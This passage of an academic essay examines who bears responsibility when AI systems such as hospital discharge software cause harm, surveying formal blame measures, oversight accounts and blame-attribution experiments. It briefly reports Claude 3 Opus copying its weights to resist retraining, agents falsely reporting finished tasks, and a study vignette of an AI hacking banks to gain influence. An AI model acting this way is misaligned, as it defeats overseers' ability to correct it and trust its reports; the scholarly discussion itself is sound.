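Chockler and Halpern also define a degree of blame, which is the degree of responsibility a party should have expected to bear, given certain beliefs. Suppose one rifle in a firing squad of ten has a live bullet and nobody knows which. The person who fires the bullet has a degree of responsibility of 1 and the others have 0, but each of the ten has a degree of blame of 1/10.

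The radiologist who discharged the woman put the chance of a bleed at 4.5 per cent, so her expected responsibility for an untreated bleed, or degree of blame, was 0.045. If she should have known that the software misses most thin bleeds, her estimate should have been about 28 per cent, and her degree of blame rises to 0.28. The formula works with either estimate, so someone has to decide separately whether she should have known, which was the difficult part of the knowledge condition.

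Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner (2018), in *Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility*, bring in the agent's options and their costs. They compare what the agent did with each alternative and take the highest result of

(increase in the probability of the harm) × (N − extra cost of the alternative) ÷ N.

If the alternative had a lower cost, its extra cost counts as 0. N is larger than any of the costs, and a larger N makes cost matter less. The discount explains why we do not usually blame people for refusing to give up their lives to save someone else.

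Suppose keeping the woman in hospital would have prevented the harm and cost one unit more than sending her home. With N set to 10, the radiologist's blameworthiness judged by her own beliefs is 0.045 × 0.9, or about 0.04. Judged by the beliefs she perhaps should have had, it is 0.28 × 0.9, or about 0.25. If N is 2, the two figures fall to about 0.02 and 0.14. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner accept that how much to discount blame for cost is somewhat subjective.

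Even a correct decision can get a positive blame score, because the formula considers one harm at a time. Someone who diverts a runaway trolley from five people towards one is fully blameworthy, in this sense, for the one death. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner therefore treat intention separately. Roughly, an agent intends a result if the agent would have acted differently had the act not affected that result. A surgeon who operates on lung cancer, knowing the operation may kill the patient, intends the operation but not the death.

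The formula can also give everyone in a group a low score. If each person in a fishing community is confident that the others will overfish, each can reasonably believe that their own catch makes little difference. Each person's degree of blameworthiness for the collapse of the fish stocks is then low, although the community's is close to 1. The same could be true of the manager and the buyer, neither of whom read the software's manual properly. Each may have expected little harm from their own carelessness, but together they could easily have prevented the injury. This supports List's case for holding organisations responsible too.

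Beckers thinks that this approach sometimes lets people off too easily. Suppose either of two doctors can send a patient for needless surgery, and each is certain that the other will do so. Neither makes the surgery more likely by recommending it, so neither is blameworthy under Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's formula. Beckers proposes that an agent is responsible for an outcome if three conditions hold:

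- The agent had control over the act.
- The act caused the outcome.
- The agent believed that another act would have made the outcome less likely, or would have left it equally likely while making the agent less likely to be its cause.

Both doctors are responsible by this test, because each could have avoided being a cause of the surgery without making the surgery more likely. Making the harm less likely takes priority over avoiding being its cause, so a doctor may not avoid being a cause if doing so makes harm to the patient more likely. Beckers considers responsibility in this sense necessary but not sufficient for blame.

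### Assigning errors to doctors and software

Qi, Schölkopf and Jin (2024), in *Causal Responsibility Attribution for Human-AI Collaboration*, adapt Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's measure to a system that decides when it is confident and refers uncertain cases to a person. They first measure how much more often this arrangement makes mistakes than a person working alone, and reduce that figure to account for any savings. They then classify each mistake as avoidable if the person alone would have got the case right, or inevitable if the person would have made the same error. The AI and whoever designed the referral rule are responsible for all avoidable errors, and for inevitable errors in cases that the AI kept. The person is responsible for inevitable errors in referred cases.

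Qi and colleagues tested this on chest X-rays that might show pneumonia. The AI's involvement lowered the system's F1 score, a measure of accuracy that reflects both missed cases and false alarms, from 0.896 to 0.831. Of the 158 errors, 73 were avoidable, 83 were inevitable errors in cases that the AI kept, and 2 were inevitable errors in cases that it referred. The AI and the designer were responsible for the first two groups, or 156 errors. Qi and colleagues include the 83, even though a referral would not have changed the result, because they hold that the AI should always consider whether asking for help could reduce the risk.

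In the experiment, a stronger neural network stood in for the doctor and a weaker one for the AI, so software also made the 2 errors assigned to "the human". The method assigns responsibility by a party's role in the process, whether or not that party is a moral agent.

The two steps can also give conflicting results. In the hospital example, the radiologists would miss 80 bleeds in 1,000 and the software would miss 50, including 30 that the radiologists would have caught. Replacing the radiologists reduces the number of errors, so that decision has a blameworthiness of 0. But the 30 errors are still avoidable, and the method assigns responsibility for them all to the software and its designer. That may be a useful reason to improve the software, but it is not evidence that anyone did wrong.

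### When the party is software

The formulas require different assumptions about the parties they score.

| Measure | Question it answers | What it assumes about a party |
|---|---|---|
| Douer and Meyer's share | How much do the person's decisions vary once we know the automation's output? | Nothing about beliefs or aims, although their predictions assume a person who maximises expected utility |
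| Chockler and Halpern's responsibility | How close did this act come to deciding the outcome? | The act could have been different |
| Chockler and Halpern's blame | How decisive should the party have expected the act to be? | Beliefs with probabilities |
| Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's blameworthiness | How much more likely did the act make the harm than another option would have, allowing for cost? | Beliefs, options and utilities |
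| Beckers's test | Did the party cause an outcome while believing that it could have avoided responsibility? | Control, beliefs and options |

These inputs are easy to supply for software. Suppose the scan software put the woman's chance of a bleed at 8 per cent and sent her home. We can call the 8 per cent its belief and list "discharge" and "keep in hospital" as its options. If we use the same costs as for the radiologist and again set N to 10, its blameworthiness is 0.08 × 0.9, or about 0.07. But the developer chose the options and probably the costs, and the software may not understand what a bleed is. We could do the same calculation for the night porter who follows a doctor's card without knowing what it is for.

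Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner set aside the question of free will and assume that agents always have choices. Beckers counts software as having control over any action that results from its program running correctly, and says the definition should require only a minimal notion of agency. These assumptions are reasonable for a formula that engineers want to apply to existing systems. But anyone who applies the formula has already assumed that the software has control, so a positive score cannot show that it controls its conduct in the way moral responsibility requires.

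It is harder to establish what a party should have believed. We might say the radiologist should have known about thin bleeds, since she could have asked the developer or read the manual. Software that only reads scans can do neither, so saying it should have given a higher probability is really a criticism of the people who trained and tested it. The case is less clear for an AI agent that could look up its own error rates, and depends partly on whether the agent could recognise a reason to do so.

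Engineers can also build such scores into a system's aims. *Counterfactual Reasoning for Causal Responsibility Attribution in Probabilistic Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) considers agents that weigh a shorter travel time against a penalty for being responsible for a collision. A developer could penalise discharge software whenever it was likely to be responsible for an untreated bleed. The penalty might make patients safer, but it would not by itself meet Fischer and Ravizza's ownership condition.

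## Responsibility for decisions that were delegated

The manager who let the software discharge patients made one decision, and the software has since made thousands. A formula can estimate how much the manager's decision raised the risk of a missed bleed, but the woman may still ask why the manager should answer for a discharge that no one at the hospital considered. Tracing bases responsibility on a fault in the original decision. Other accounts base it on something that continues afterwards, such as supervising the software or setting the rules it follows. Some of these no longer apply once no doctor looks at the individual patient.

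### Supervising a machine that does most of the work

Two car crashes in 2016 drew opposite responses from the companies involved. In February one of Google's self-driving cars hit a bus in California, and Google admitted that "we clearly bear some responsibility". In May a Tesla on autopilot drove into a truck, killing the man in the car, and Tesla emphasised that its customer is "always in control and responsible". Nyholm (2017) argues in *Attributing Agency to Automated Systems* that each response can make sense, depending on who supervises the car.

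Nyholm grants that a self-driving car is an agent of a limited kind. It pursues a goal, follows traffic rules and defers to people who can stop it, but it can't defend its conduct or change it in response to criticism. Nyholm compares it to a small child. A child playing with toys while a parent watches is acting alone, but a child who rakes leaves because the parent asked is taking part in the parent's project, even if the child does all the raking. A car that takes its destination from a passenger is likewise working with people, not independently. If an adult plans a bank robbery and has a child carry the gun and do most of the work, we hold the adult responsible.

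Nyholm identifies the responsible people by asking who supervises the system, who can start, stop or take over from it, whose preferences it follows, who is best placed to watch it, and who understands roughly how it works. De Jong (2019) objects in *The Retribution-Gap and Responsibility-Loci Related to Robots and Automated Technologies* that these questions can have different answers. In the woman's case, the hospital can switch the software off, the developer chose its threshold, and a doctor reviews its performance. These people may never have met, so they are hardly one team. De Jong doubts that giving each of them a small share of the blame would add up to the right total.

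That doubt depends on the assumption that responsibility comes in a fixed amount. If it doesn't, it matters less that the answers differ, because each one identifies somebody with a different duty. Whoever can stop the software should do so when it fails, and whoever watches it should report the failures. It is harder to answer De Jong's other worry, that it may be impossible to find out who was responsible for what if several companies wrote parts of the software.

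Köhler (2020), in *Instrumental Robots*, objects that supervising something is not the same as acting together with it. On the philosopher Michael Bratman's account, two people go for a walk together only if each intends that they both walk, each means to fit their plans to the other's, and both know this. A passenger only intends to use the car to get home, and the car can do its job without any intention about the two of them. Köhler therefore treats AI systems as instruments, like police dogs. A dog is an agent too, and nobody can fully predict it, but its trainer must prepare it properly and warn the buyer of the risks, and its handler must protect bystanders. Köhler thinks designers and users of AI should meet stricter standards, because they have more control over an AI system than over a dog. If everyone has met the standards and harm still occurs, the harm is an accident.

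Köhler's account fits the woman's case better. The robber in Nyholm's example wanted the robbery to happen, and he would be just as responsible if he had trained a dog to carry off the money. But nobody at the hospital wanted to send home a patient with a bleed, so giving the software its goal can't by itself make anyone responsible for its mistake. Responsibility depends on whether people took enough care in choosing, testing and using the software.

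At Level III, nobody has to check individual discharges, so supervision can make people answerable only for the software's general performance. Nyholm accepts that a responsibility gap could arise if people could no longer stop or update a system.

A company can also misuse the idea of supervision. The radiologist with 72 seconds for each recommendation is officially a supervisor but can't do the job. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026), using a term from the researcher Madeleine Elish, warns against such a "moral crumple zone", in which an organisation gives people a place in a chain of delegation merely to absorb liability. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) recommends that organisations check before an incident whether the person they hold responsible has the authority, information, tools and time to intervene. If not, they can move the responsibility to someone who does.

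### Giving the machine a share

If the software does most of the work, perhaps some of the responsibility belongs to it. *Distributed responsibility in human–machine interactions* (Strasser, 2021) explores this possibility, assuming that moral agency comes in degrees and that some machines could have a little of it. Responsibility could be divided by ability, with more going to whoever can better foresee and influence the results. It could also be divided by social role, as when parents bear more responsibility than their children, even if a child has a relevant skill that the parent lacks.

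The two methods usually agree for parents and children but often disagree for people and machines, because a machine can process more data and react faster than a person, and people may be unable to predict what it will do. Strasser therefore asks whether social roles should always prevail.

The discharge agent reads every scan and note, while the doctor who reviews its performance sees only a sample. If responsibility depended on ability, the agent might bear the larger share. But its abilities only give it influence over what happens, and influence is not enough to deserve blame. A child who knows more about mushrooms than her parents may decide what the family picks without understanding what it would mean to poison someone. Strasser's question therefore arises only for a machine that already has some moral agency. Strasser also doubts that responsibility can be split into shares like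 a pizza.

### Responsibility across a network

People already divide responsibility for road safety. Müller points out that the maker is responsible for the car's technical safety, the driver for the driving, the mechanic for the maintenance and the authorities for the roads. Mariarosaria Taddeo and Luciano Floridi extend this to AI, writing that "with distributed agency comes distributed responsibility".

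Floridi has developed the idea into "faultless responsibility", which concerns harms that result from many small actions, none of them necessarily wrong in itself. Under his proposal, everyone in the network whose action contributed to the harm is fully responsible by default, whatever they intended, unless they can show why they should not be. This resembles strict liability and gives everyone in the network a reason to watch for harm.

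Faultless responsibility applies at every level of autonomy because it requires only a contribution to the outcome, but it also applies to too many people. Bleher and Braun note that the possible moral agents behind a medical AI system include everyone whose data went into it. If an earlier patient's scan helped train the discharge software, that patient contributed to the woman's injury and would start out fully responsible for it. The earlier patient could easily be excused, but a default with so many exceptions doesn't help the woman much. Faultless responsibility is more useful for deciding who should help prevent the next injury than for deciding whom to blame.

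Bleher and Braun begin with a case in which responsibility was already shared before any software was used. At a hospital's tumour board, cancer specialists, radiologists, pathologists and surgeons discuss a patient and agree on a treatment. A digital tumour board for breast cancer compares a patient's data with earlier patients' data and their doctors' decisions. It scores the options, such as radiation or surgery, and lists similar cases. Its recommendation therefore depends partly on the judgement of doctors who never met the patient, and even its developers may be unable to explain the score.

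Bleher and Braun argue that responsibility gaps appear when people mismanage how responsibility is spread, and are not an inevitable result of using software. Managing it well may even produce a fairer arrangement than the old one. For example, the hospital and the developer could agree in advance who will count missed bleeds and who must act on the count. Such agreements become more important as autonomy rises. The digital tumour board only advises, so a doctor still decides. At Level III, somebody has to reassign that doctor's duties, and usually only the hospital has the authority to do so.

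### The hospital as the responsible agent

Christian List and Philip Pettit hold that an agent must represent how things are, have goals for how they should be, and be able to act when the two don't match. A hospital can meet these conditions through its incident records, its targets and its procedures for changing how staff work. A simple robot that tidies a room can also meet them, so List's test for responsibility also requires judgements about right and wrong.

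One reason to attribute a decision to the hospital itself is that the decision may not match what the hospital's members think. Suppose a committee of three must decide whether to let software discharge patients. Under its rules, the hospital will use the software if a majority thinks it is accurate enough and a majority thinks staff can monitor it.

| Member | Accurate enough? | Can staff monitor it? | Should it discharge patients? |
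|---|---|---|---|
| Surgeon | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Radiologist | Yes | No | No |
| Nurse | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

The hospital adopts the software, although two of the three members oppose it. Philosophers call this a discursive dilemma, and *Higher-Order Responsibility* (2025) says it is problematic to hold any individual responsible for the group's choice in such cases. The radiologist and the nurse each answered honestly and got a result they opposed. But they could still have objected to the rules or warned their colleagues, so the hospital's responsibility need not excuse its members.

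Courtenage describes how an organisation could meet the control and knowledge conditions. It has control if it can consider several options, evaluate them and carry out its choice. The philosopher Peter French located this ability in a company's decision structure, made up of a chart of who does what and policies for how they decide. The organisation has the necessary knowledge if its policies define what counts as harm and its committees take harm into account. *A three-dimensional typology of agency for advanced AI systems* (2026) names List and Kendy Hess among the defenders of moral agency in organisations, and Raul Hakli and Pekka Mäkelä among those who reject it for both organisations and robots.

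People design both organisations and machines, but an organisation's choices depend on human members who can choose freely. Courtenage compares a designer's influence on a machine to covert manipulation. This difference is a reason to think that only organisations could be responsible.

This reply weakens as a hospital automates more of its work. If software discharges the patients, reviews its own records and drafts the incident reports, the hospital's conduct depends less on anyone's free choice. Schmitz and Bryson (2025), in *A Moral Agency Framework for Legitimate Integration of AI in Bureaucracies*, see a similar danger in government offices, where officials with different moral outlooks correct one another by questioning instructions or reporting wrongdoing. A hospital that hands discharges to a single agent may no longer have a nurse who would refuse to send an elderly woman home at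 two in the morning.

Schmitz and Bryson argue that any loss of responsibility inside an organisation results from how people designed the organisation and its technology. They say public bodies should keep clear lines of human accountability, make sure staff can verify that the AI works, and keep AI out of any role where it makes the organisation less legitimate or less able to serve the public in the long term. The organisational account can therefore still hold at Level III, as long as people in the hospital learn about failures and can change the policy, but it begins to fail when they delegate those tasks too.

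List extends the comparison between organisations and AI to regulation, suggesting that regulators should allow autonomous systems in high-stakes settings only if the systems can function as moral agents or somebody else has accepted liability. Discharge software that only reads scans does not meet the first condition, so the hospital or the developer would have to accept liability before the hospital used it. The woman would then be compensated without anyone having to settle whether somebody deserves blame.

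### Why software is not like an employee

Hospitals have long delegated decisions to people they can't watch. Economists study this with principal–agent theory, in which a principal delegates work to an agent who has different interests and knows things the principal doesn't. Suppose a hospital pays an outside radiologist for each scan she reads. She earns more by reading quickly, and the hospital can't see how carefully she looks. But it can reread a sample of her scans and reduce her pay if she misses too much, which gives her a reason to be careful with all of them.

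Baum and colleagues argue that this model fits AI badly, because an AI agent doesn't have rival interests that a principal can align with incentives. It may instead have dispositions, produced by training or developed later, that differ from what the principal wants. The discharge agent doesn't skim scans to earn more, and the hospital can't dock its pay. Schmitz and Bryson similarly argue that penalties can influence officials because they care about losing time, rank or income, but nothing guarantees that an AI system will respond the same way.

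*Accountability Asymmetry and Structural Trust in Autonomous AI Systems* (2026) describes an AI agent that rescues a failed physics simulation by reading the error logs, changing the settings and running the job again. A scientist doing this task knows that a reckless shortcut could affect her own future, which makes her careful from the start. If the agent takes the shortcut, people investigate and repair the damage, but the agent doesn't face the consequences that she would.

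The contrast may not last, because developers can penalise a model during training, and Claude 3 Opus's attempts to copy its weights suggest that a model may resist this. A system that resists retraining has something like an interest of its own. The hospital would then face the problem of hidden conduct that economists describe, without a dependable way to reward good conduct. The economic model does fit the relationship between the hospital and the developer. The developer profits from sales and knows more than the hospital about the software's weaknesses, and a contract with penalties for undisclosed errors can change the developer's behaviour.

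Employees also learn what matters without detailed instructions. A new doctor learns from colleagues how cautious her hospital is with blood thinners, and her supervisor can ask whether she understands why. Baum and colleagues argue that people can't rely on this with an AI agent, so they must state their expectations explicitly. A language model has probably been trained on a lot of text about blood thinners, but it can't take the hospital's shortage of night staff into account unless someone gives it that information.

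### Tracking and tracing

Meaningful human control became a standard in the debate about autonomous weapons. *Reasons underdetermination in meaningful human control* points out that adding a person does not guarantee control, because the system may work too fast and on too large a scale for anyone to supervise. *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, 2018) therefore proposes two conditions for control that don't require a person to approve each action. It adapts them from Fischer and Ravizza's conditions for individual responsibility, treating the machine as part of the mechanism through which people act.

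The tracking condition says that the system must respond to the human moral reasons that are relevant in the circumstances, and to the facts that bear on them. For the woman's case, an investigator could check it in three steps:

1. Identify the relevant reasons. A patient with a bleed should not go home, and a blood thinner makes the danger greater.
2. Ask whether the software would act differently if the facts were different. It should discharge her if her scan is healthy and keep her in if there is a thin bleed.
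3. Ask whether it would act differently if people's reasons changed. If the hospital decided to keep everyone on blood thinners overnight, software that never sees prescriptions could not comply.

Good test results don't prove that a system passes the second step. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe a program that learned to tell wolves from huskies in photographs. It classified new pictures correctly only because most of the wolves stood in snow, and it would have called a husky in snow a wolf. Scan software could fail in the same way if most of the scans showing bleeds in its training data came from one type of scanner and it learned to recognise the scanner.

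The tracing condition requires that at least one person who designs or uses the system understand, or be in a position to understand, what it can do and what effects it may have. The same person must also be able to understand that others may rightly hold them responsible for those effects. Suppose the developer's engineers know that the software misses thin bleeds, but assume that the hospital is responsible for any harm. The hospital's manager accepts that responsibility but believes that the software finds almost everything. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe a military version of this case and conclude that there is a responsibility gap, because nobody has both the knowledge and the sense of responsibility.

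That conclusion depends on what "in a position to understand" means. If the weakness was on page 60 of the manual, the manager could have discovered it and arguably meets the condition. That raises the familiar question of what someone should have known. The condition is more useful before an accident, when the hospital can still correct the misunderstanding. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* mentions a study that applied tracking and tracing in interviews with 103 users of Tesla's driving software, and suggests similar interviews for people who work with AI agents. If the engineers and the manager gave different answers to the paper's questions about when a person must approve an action, the hospital would know that they did not share an understanding of who was responsible.

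A system can meet both conditions and still be used to do wrong. If a hospital wants to empty its beds and its software serves that aim by discharging patients who need care, the hospital is to blame because it has control. The conditions also don't settle whose reasons the software should track. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven accept that this is a moral question on which people may disagree.

Giulio Mecacci and Santoni de Sio later distinguished near reasons from distant ones. Near reasons concern the action at hand, such as braking for a pedestrian. Distant reasons are broader plans and values, such as getting home safely rather than quickly. A car may brake for every pedestrian and still drive in a way its passenger would reject. Similarly, there could be a good near reason for each of the discharge agent's decisions, because the scan looked clear and another patient needed the bed.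 Together, though, those decisions could send home many frail people who live alone, which would conflict with the hospital's commitment to discharge people safely.

The two conditions don't rule out Level III. The hospital could also make them easier to meet by sending the scans of patients on blood thinners to a radiologist. This would limit the situations the software encounters, as a city might do for self-driving cars by building separate lanes.

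*Beyond Algorithmic Oversight* (Omeljančiuk, Peičius and colleagues, 2026) sets a stricter standard for medicine. It requires that clinical judgement come first, that nobody force automation on doctors, that people can trace and explain what a system did, that patients know about its use, and that doctors keep their authority. This would probably exclude software that discharges patients without a doctor. But keeping a doctor involved does not guarantee that she exercises judgement. A study cited in the paper estimates that 5 to 30 per cent of clinical decisions involve false confirmation, in which a doctor uncritically accepts a program's agreement with her own mistaken view.

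### Setting the rules beforehand

Baum and colleagues want overseers to set rules before an agent starts, which they regard as a way to make the agent track distant reasons. Their main example is an agent that manages a research leader's correspondence. It has a good reason each time it declines a meeting, but after a week most of the people it has turned down are students, who tend to ask at short notice. The research leader cares about mentoring and would object to this pattern.

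The rules should cover what the agent is for, what it may not do, what it should consider when the rules don't settle a case, and when it must hand over to a person. For the discharge agent, they might say:

- Send home patients who no longer need hospital care.
- Never discharge someone on blood thinners before a doctor has opened the scan.
- Consider whether anyone will be at home with the patient.
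- Ask a doctor if the scan and the notes conflict.

If the overseer finds a problem in the records that she didn't foresee, such as many patients going home alone at night, she can add a rule about it. This works only if the agent can treat the rules as reasons that may have exceptions, a person can read the records, and changes take effect quickly. Baum and colleagues hold that people should postpone using high-risk agents that cannot meet these requirements. They also cite tests in which agents reported finishing tasks they had not finished, so a hospital would need records that don't depend on the agent's own account.

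The philosopher Herman Veluwenkamp has raised a further problem with using reasons to assign responsibility. Everyone has a reason to prevent strokes, so software that responds to that reason could be under anyone's control. Baum and colleagues reply that the reasons in the rules are tied to someone's role. Unlike a passer-by, the overseer has a duty to protect these particular patients because of her job.

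Who must answer also depends on which of their four kinds of failure occurred. The overseer may be to blame for failures of specification or inspection, because she writes the rules and reads the records. The provider must answer for failures of translation or compliance, and for supplying unreadable records. Baum and colleagues reject the idea that responsibility is a fixed amount to be divided, so more than one party may owe a full answer for the same injury.

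Baum and colleagues' account covers only one person overseeing one or more agents. It leaves out cases in which several people share the oversight, several agents negotiate with one another, or the overseer is an institution. A discharge agent in a real hospital could easily involve all three. The account works for a Level III system with one clear overseer, but a hospital would also need an organisational account of who must answer for the agent's decisions when the radiologists, the bed managers and the board each set some of the rules.

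### Answering without being at fault

According to Baum and colleagues, the overseer must answer for the harm even if her rules were good and she read the records carefully. David Shoemaker holds that people are answerable only for what reflects their judgement, and only if they had an opportunity to respond to the reasons against it. This implies that the overseer need not answer for harm she could not have foreseen, because she had no such opportunity.

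Maximilian Kiener, one of Baum's co-authors, replies that there are two kinds of opportunity. On the night after the scanner's manufacturer changed how it sharpened images, the overseer had no chance to realise that the software would miss the woman's bleed. But the overseer had already had months to take precautions against missed bleeds in general. Taking precautions is a way of responding to the reasons against a harm, so in Kiener's view she had the opportunity that answerability requires.

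This explains how the overseer could have responded to those reasons, but it is less clear why she owes the woman an answer if she responded well. Perhaps the best explanation is that the woman can't know whether the overseer took proper care until she hears the answer. The overseer may be able to show that the discharge was justified, that she had an excuse, or that preventing this harm was not part of her role. If she can't show any of these, she may owe an apology. The woman is entitled to ask even if nobody can reconstruct what the software did.

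One objection concerns moral luck. Suppose two overseers write identical rules with equal care, but only one has a patient whose bleed the rules fail to cover. Only that overseer has an injury to answer for. Baum and colleagues concede that their account moves luck around without removing it, and say that accepting some luck is part of taking on a role. They add that bad luck need not lead to blame, because an overseer who could not have anticipated the case has an excuse. This reply is fair as long as people distinguish having to answer for an injury from being to blame for it. In a hospital where every request for an explanation sounds like an accusation, the unlucky overseer may suffer much as if she were to blame.

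Another objection is that written rules and regular inspections can create an illusion of control. A hospital might file a monthly report on its discharge agent without anyone ever acting on it. Baum and colleagues admit that their requirements can't prevent this, but think they make it easier to detect. An investigator could compare the reports with the agent's records to see whether any inspection led to a change. An overseer who treated inspections as a formality would still have to answer for the harm, and would find it much harder to justify herself.

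Kiener has separately proposed that people can take responsibility voluntarily. Just as a patient can permit an operation by consenting to it, a person could become answerable for harm caused by an AI system by declaring, before or after the harm, that she takes responsibility for it. Kiener contrasts this with Marc Champagne and Ryan Tonkens's proposal that a military commander accept blame and punishment in advance for whatever an autonomous weapon does. Taking on a duty to answer for harm is easier to defend than accepting blame in advance, because promising to accept blame doesn't make someone deserve it.

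Someone could voluntarily take responsibility at any level of autonomy, even for a harm that nobody's role covers. Suppose another hospital uses the scan software on children, against the developer's instructions, and one is harmed. The developer might still choose to answer the parents' questions, but unlike an overseer whose role makes her answerable, it could also refuse. After the crashes in 2016, both Google and Tesla promised to improve their cars, but only Google accepted any responsibility.

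## How people assign blame in experiments

Psychologists and economists study whom people blame when a machine makes a mistake. This is separate from the moral question of who should answer for it, on which Google and Tesla took positions when Google accepted some responsibility for its crash and Tesla did not. In some experiments, participants read about an accident and rate how much they blame each party involved. In others, participants can hand a decision to software, and researchers observe what they do.

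### What ratings of blame can show

Blame ratings cannot establish who deserves blame. If most people in a survey blamed the radiologist for missing a bleed that no competent reader could have seen, they would be mistaken.

Still, how people assign blame sometimes bears on how they ought to. Philosophers often argue from intuitions about cases, as Lang and colleagues do when they find it strange that the deferential radiologist should bear all the responsibility. If few people shared that intuition, the argument would need other support. Experiments can also show that people's judgements depend on something morally irrelevant, which is a reason to distrust those judgements. In an American malpractice trial, ordinary people may decide whether a doctor took reasonable care, so their judgements can affect whether she is held liable. If experiments show that a certain way of delegating makes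 people dishonest, anyone who sets up such an arrangement should have known the risk.

### Who decided to commit the crime

In *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*, Carro and Lagnado (2026) had participants read about an AI system that hacked hundreds of bank accounts. Participants rated each party from 0 to 100 on how much it caused the losses, how much blame it deserved and how well it could have foreseen the losses. They also rated how likely the losses would have been without that party.

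The story had three versions, each read by just over 50 people. In the low-agency version, a user told the AI to make money by hacking accounts at a particular bank. In the medium-agency version, he asked it only to "generate money quickly", and the AI decided to hack the bank. In the high-agency version, he told the AI only that he had political plans and wanted to fund a campaign. The AI inferred that money would increase its own influence and hacked the bank without being asked to do anything.

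In the low-agency version, participants gave the user an average of 87 points of blame and the AI 47. In the medium version, where the AI chose the means, the user got 50 and the AI 74. The scores were almost the same in the high version, where the AI also chose the goal: 49 for the user and 73 for the AI. Ratings of causation followed the same pattern.

Carro and Lagnado suggest that the AI's autonomy explains the fall in the user's blame from the low version to the medium one. But he orders a crime only in the low version, so his blame would fall even if participants ignored the AI's autonomy. The medium and high versions are a better test because he orders no crime in either, and the extra autonomy made no clear difference between them. It is also odd that he received 49 points of blame in the high version for talking about his plans, which would be unfair if he did nothing wrong.

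The researchers then swapped the roles, so that the AI gave the instructions and a person did the hacking. The table compares average blame for people and AI systems that did the same thing.

| What the party did | Blame if a person did it | Blame if an AI did it |
|---|---|---|
| Ordered the hacking | 87 | 57 |
| Hacked the bank on orders | 87 | 47 |
| Asked only for money | 50 | 25 |
| Decided to hack the bank after a request for money | 94 | 74 |

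People received more blame than AI systems in every role. Carro and Lagnado think this is because a person seems freer to refuse. Someone who robs a bank because a chatbot told him to could have refused, so his obedience suggests that he wanted the money too. An AI that obeys an order may seem to have no aim of its own.

This fits the second row of the table well but the last row less so. In that last case, nobody had ordered the AI to hack anything, and the story says it decided to do so autonomously, yet it still received 20 points less than a person. Perhaps participants accepted that the AI had acted without supervision but doubted that it could govern itself by reasons. The experiment did not test this distinction.

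Earlier research often found a similar difference, but not always. *Trusting machines with morality* (Hüholt and Szech, 2026) cites 2020 work by Awad and colleagues, on cars that a person and a machine control together, as evidence that people blame AI less than humans for the same violation. But Carro and Lagnado list two other studies in which people blamed automated vehicles more than the humans involved, and a healthcare study in which people and AI systems received similar blame.

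### Whether people share out a fixed amount of blame

In another experiment, Carro and Lagnado added the AI's developer, which had either ignored worrying test results or failed to run the tests. Participants thought the developer had contributed heavily to the losses. They rated the user as less of a cause than before, but their ratings of the AI hardly changed.

In another experiment, the AI was described as two components, a language model that planned the hacking and a tool that carried it out. Blame for a user who had asked only for money fell from 50 to 28, although his actions were the same as before.

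Participants seem to have blamed the user less when the AI was divided into a language model and a tool, but without keeping to a fixed total. They rated each party on a separate scale, and the total rose from about 123 points for the user and the undivided AI to 177 for the user, the language model and the tool. The same intuition could mislead people in the woman's case. If a lawyer described the discharge software as a chain of six programs, the hospital might seem less blameworthy even though it had made the same decision to use them.

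Carro and Lagnado think their results count against the responsibility gap, because participants still held people responsible when the AI was highly autonomous. But Matthias and Sparrow argued that nobody would deserve to be held responsible, not that the public would stop blaming people. If participants blame a man for confiding in a chatbot, their blame is poor evidence that anyone deserves it.

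### Working alongside an AI system

In Carro and Lagnado's stories, participants knew who had decided to do wrong. Nyilasy, Bastian and colleagues (2026) did not specify this in *AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-human teams*. In their first study, 302 people imagined working in a team of two that approved bank loans. After complaints of discrimination, an audit found the team responsible but did not identify which member had made the mistake. The other member was an AI system for half the participants and a human colleague for the rest.

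Participants then used a slider to divide responsibility between themselves and their teammate, with 100 meaning they were responsible. The average was 48 with an AI teammate and 41 with a human one. The difference was larger in three further studies, at about 9 to 14 points. The effect appeared whether participants judged themselves or someone else, and it was about as large for a filing error as for falsifying clients' financial information.

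Nyilasy and colleagues attribute the shift in responsibility to perceived autonomy. In the second study, participants rated the person as able to act more independently than the AI, and this difference statistically accounted for about 44 per cent of the shift. Participants also thought that an AI had much less of a mind than a human colleague, but that did not explain the shift.

The researchers measured perceived autonomy but did not vary it, so they can't rule out that participants first decided to hold the person responsible and then described that person as more independent. A stronger test would give the final say to the AI in some versions and to the person in others.

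The slider also forces participants to treat responsibility as a fixed amount, so whatever they withhold from the AI goes to the person. They could not answer that the bank was responsible for pairing the two without proper checks, or that neither team member was at fault. The results may therefore show only that people consider an AI system less suited to bearing responsibility, not that they think worse of the person working with it. If a survey made people divide responsibility for the missed bleed between the radiologist and the software, anyone who thought software cannot be responsible would have to give her all of it, even if she had only 72 seconds for the scan.

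Nyilasy and colleagues argue that participants should have split responsibility evenly, because they had no reason to suspect either team member. That would be right for two people, but if the AI is not a moral agent, an even split assigns half the responsibility to something that cannot bear it. Assigning all of it to the person would not be justified either, because nothing in the story shows that the person did wrong.

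### Mock juries and the missed bleed

Two mock-jury studies by Bernstein and colleagues are closer to the woman's case. Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) describes the first, in which more than 1,300 members of the public considered two lawsuits against a radiologist. In one, the radiologist had missed bleeding in a stroke patient's brain, and in the other, an abnormality in a patient's chest, which delayed treatment and led to the patient's death. One group read nothing about AI, while the other four received different information about it, such as whether it had flagged the abnormality and how often it made errors. The researchers warn that a radiologist who misses something could be worse off with AI than without it.

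Judging radiologists more harshly for dismissing a correct flag is partly reasonable. A flag is a reason to look again, so it weakens the excuse that the radiologist could not have known about the bleed. But jurors already know that the patient was bleeding when they learn about the flag, which makes the flag seem more convincing than it was at the time. In the earlier example of fairly accurate software, half of all flagged patients had no bleed. A radiologist using that software would have to reject many flags to do the job well. Jurors therefore need to know the error rates before they can tell whether rejecting a particular flag was careless.

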